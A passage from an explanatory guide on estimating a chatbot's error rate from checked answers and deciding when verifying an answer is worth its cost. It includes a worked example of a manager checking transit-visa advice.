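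4. Work out whether a check is worth what it costs.
5. If it is, use a source that gets its information in a different way. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake.

A short run of right answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A source that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20 questions right (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 20 questions rules out only error rates above about 14%.

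| Right answers, with no errors | Highest error rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 14% is a cautious upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after n checked answers is (errors + 1)/(n + 2). For 20 right answers out of 20, that is 1/22, or about 5%. Both figures assume that the checked questions are typical of the ones the person will ask later.

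### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking.

Suppose a source is wrong 5% of the time and a £20 check catches 80% of its errors. If acting on a wrong answer would cost £2,000, the check saves 5% × 80% × £2,000 = £80 on average, so it is worth making. If a wrong answer would cost only £100, the check saves £4 on average and isn't worth making.

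A rough error rate is enough to decide whether to make a check. With £2,000 at stake, a £20 check is worth making unless the error rate is below 1.25%, and it would take almost 240 right answers in a row to rule out a higher rate. With £100 at stake, the check isn't worth making even at an error rate of 14%, because it would save only £11.20 on average.

The rule leaves out the possibility that a check leads someone to reject a right answer. If that happens often, the resulting harm should be counted against checking. The woman with the headache doesn't need to do the calculation, because her possible loss is so large.

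### A transit visa, from start to finish

Suppose an office manager who books flights for a small company asks a chatbot whether her colleagues need a visa to change planes in a particular country. A wrong "no" may lead the airline to refuse to let someone board, which would cost about £2,000, while a wrong "yes" would waste about £100 on an application.

She keeps separate records for the chatbot's "yes" and "no" answers because a wrong "no" does much more harm. All 20 of the "no" answers she has checked against official rules were right, and from this she estimates that about 5% are wrong.

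One of her colleagues now has to change planes in a country that is new to her. She thinks he needs a visa and writes that down. Then she asks the chatbot whether he needs one, without mentioning her view, and it answers no.

Reading the official rules would take her an hour, worth about £20, and would catch about 80% of errors. That would be worth doing even if she had no opinion of her own, and it is worth more because she disagrees with the chatbot. Suppose she is right about visas 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the chatbot's. Only the chatbot is right in 95% × 20% = 19% of cases, and only she is right in 5% × 80% = 4%. So when they disagree, the chatbot is wrong 4 times out of 23, or about 17% of the time, and the check saves about £280 on average. If they had agreed, the chance of error would have been about 1.3%, and the check would have saved about £21, hardly more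 than it costs.

A second chatbot might have learnt from the same out-of-date web page, so she reads the rules on the country's government website. Her colleague does need a visa, so she applies for one. The chatbot's "no" answers have now been right 20 times out of 21, which raises her estimate of their error rate to 2/23, or about 9%. The highest error rate compatible with her record rises from 14% to about 21%.

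If the chatbot had said he needed a visa, she could have applied without checking. Even if 20% of such answers were wrong, checking would save only 20% × 80% × £100 = £16 on average.

### When to revise the estimate

She should test the chatbot again after its developer updates the model, because her record covers only the old version. If the update has raised the error rate to 20%, five new checks have a 67% chance of revealing at least one error, ten have an 89% chance and 20 have almost a 99% chance. Until she has finished these checks, she should verify any answer that could cost the company a lot if it is wrong.

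Her record can also go out of date even if the chatbot doesn't change. A country may change its visa rules, and the chatbot may keep giving the old answer. If she starts asking about work permits, she needs a new record for those.

She should also check a few answers at random, even when the possible loss is small. Answers she disagrees with are wrong more often than the rest, so a record of only those would make the chatbot look less reliable than it is. It would also miss every mistake that she and the chatbot both make.
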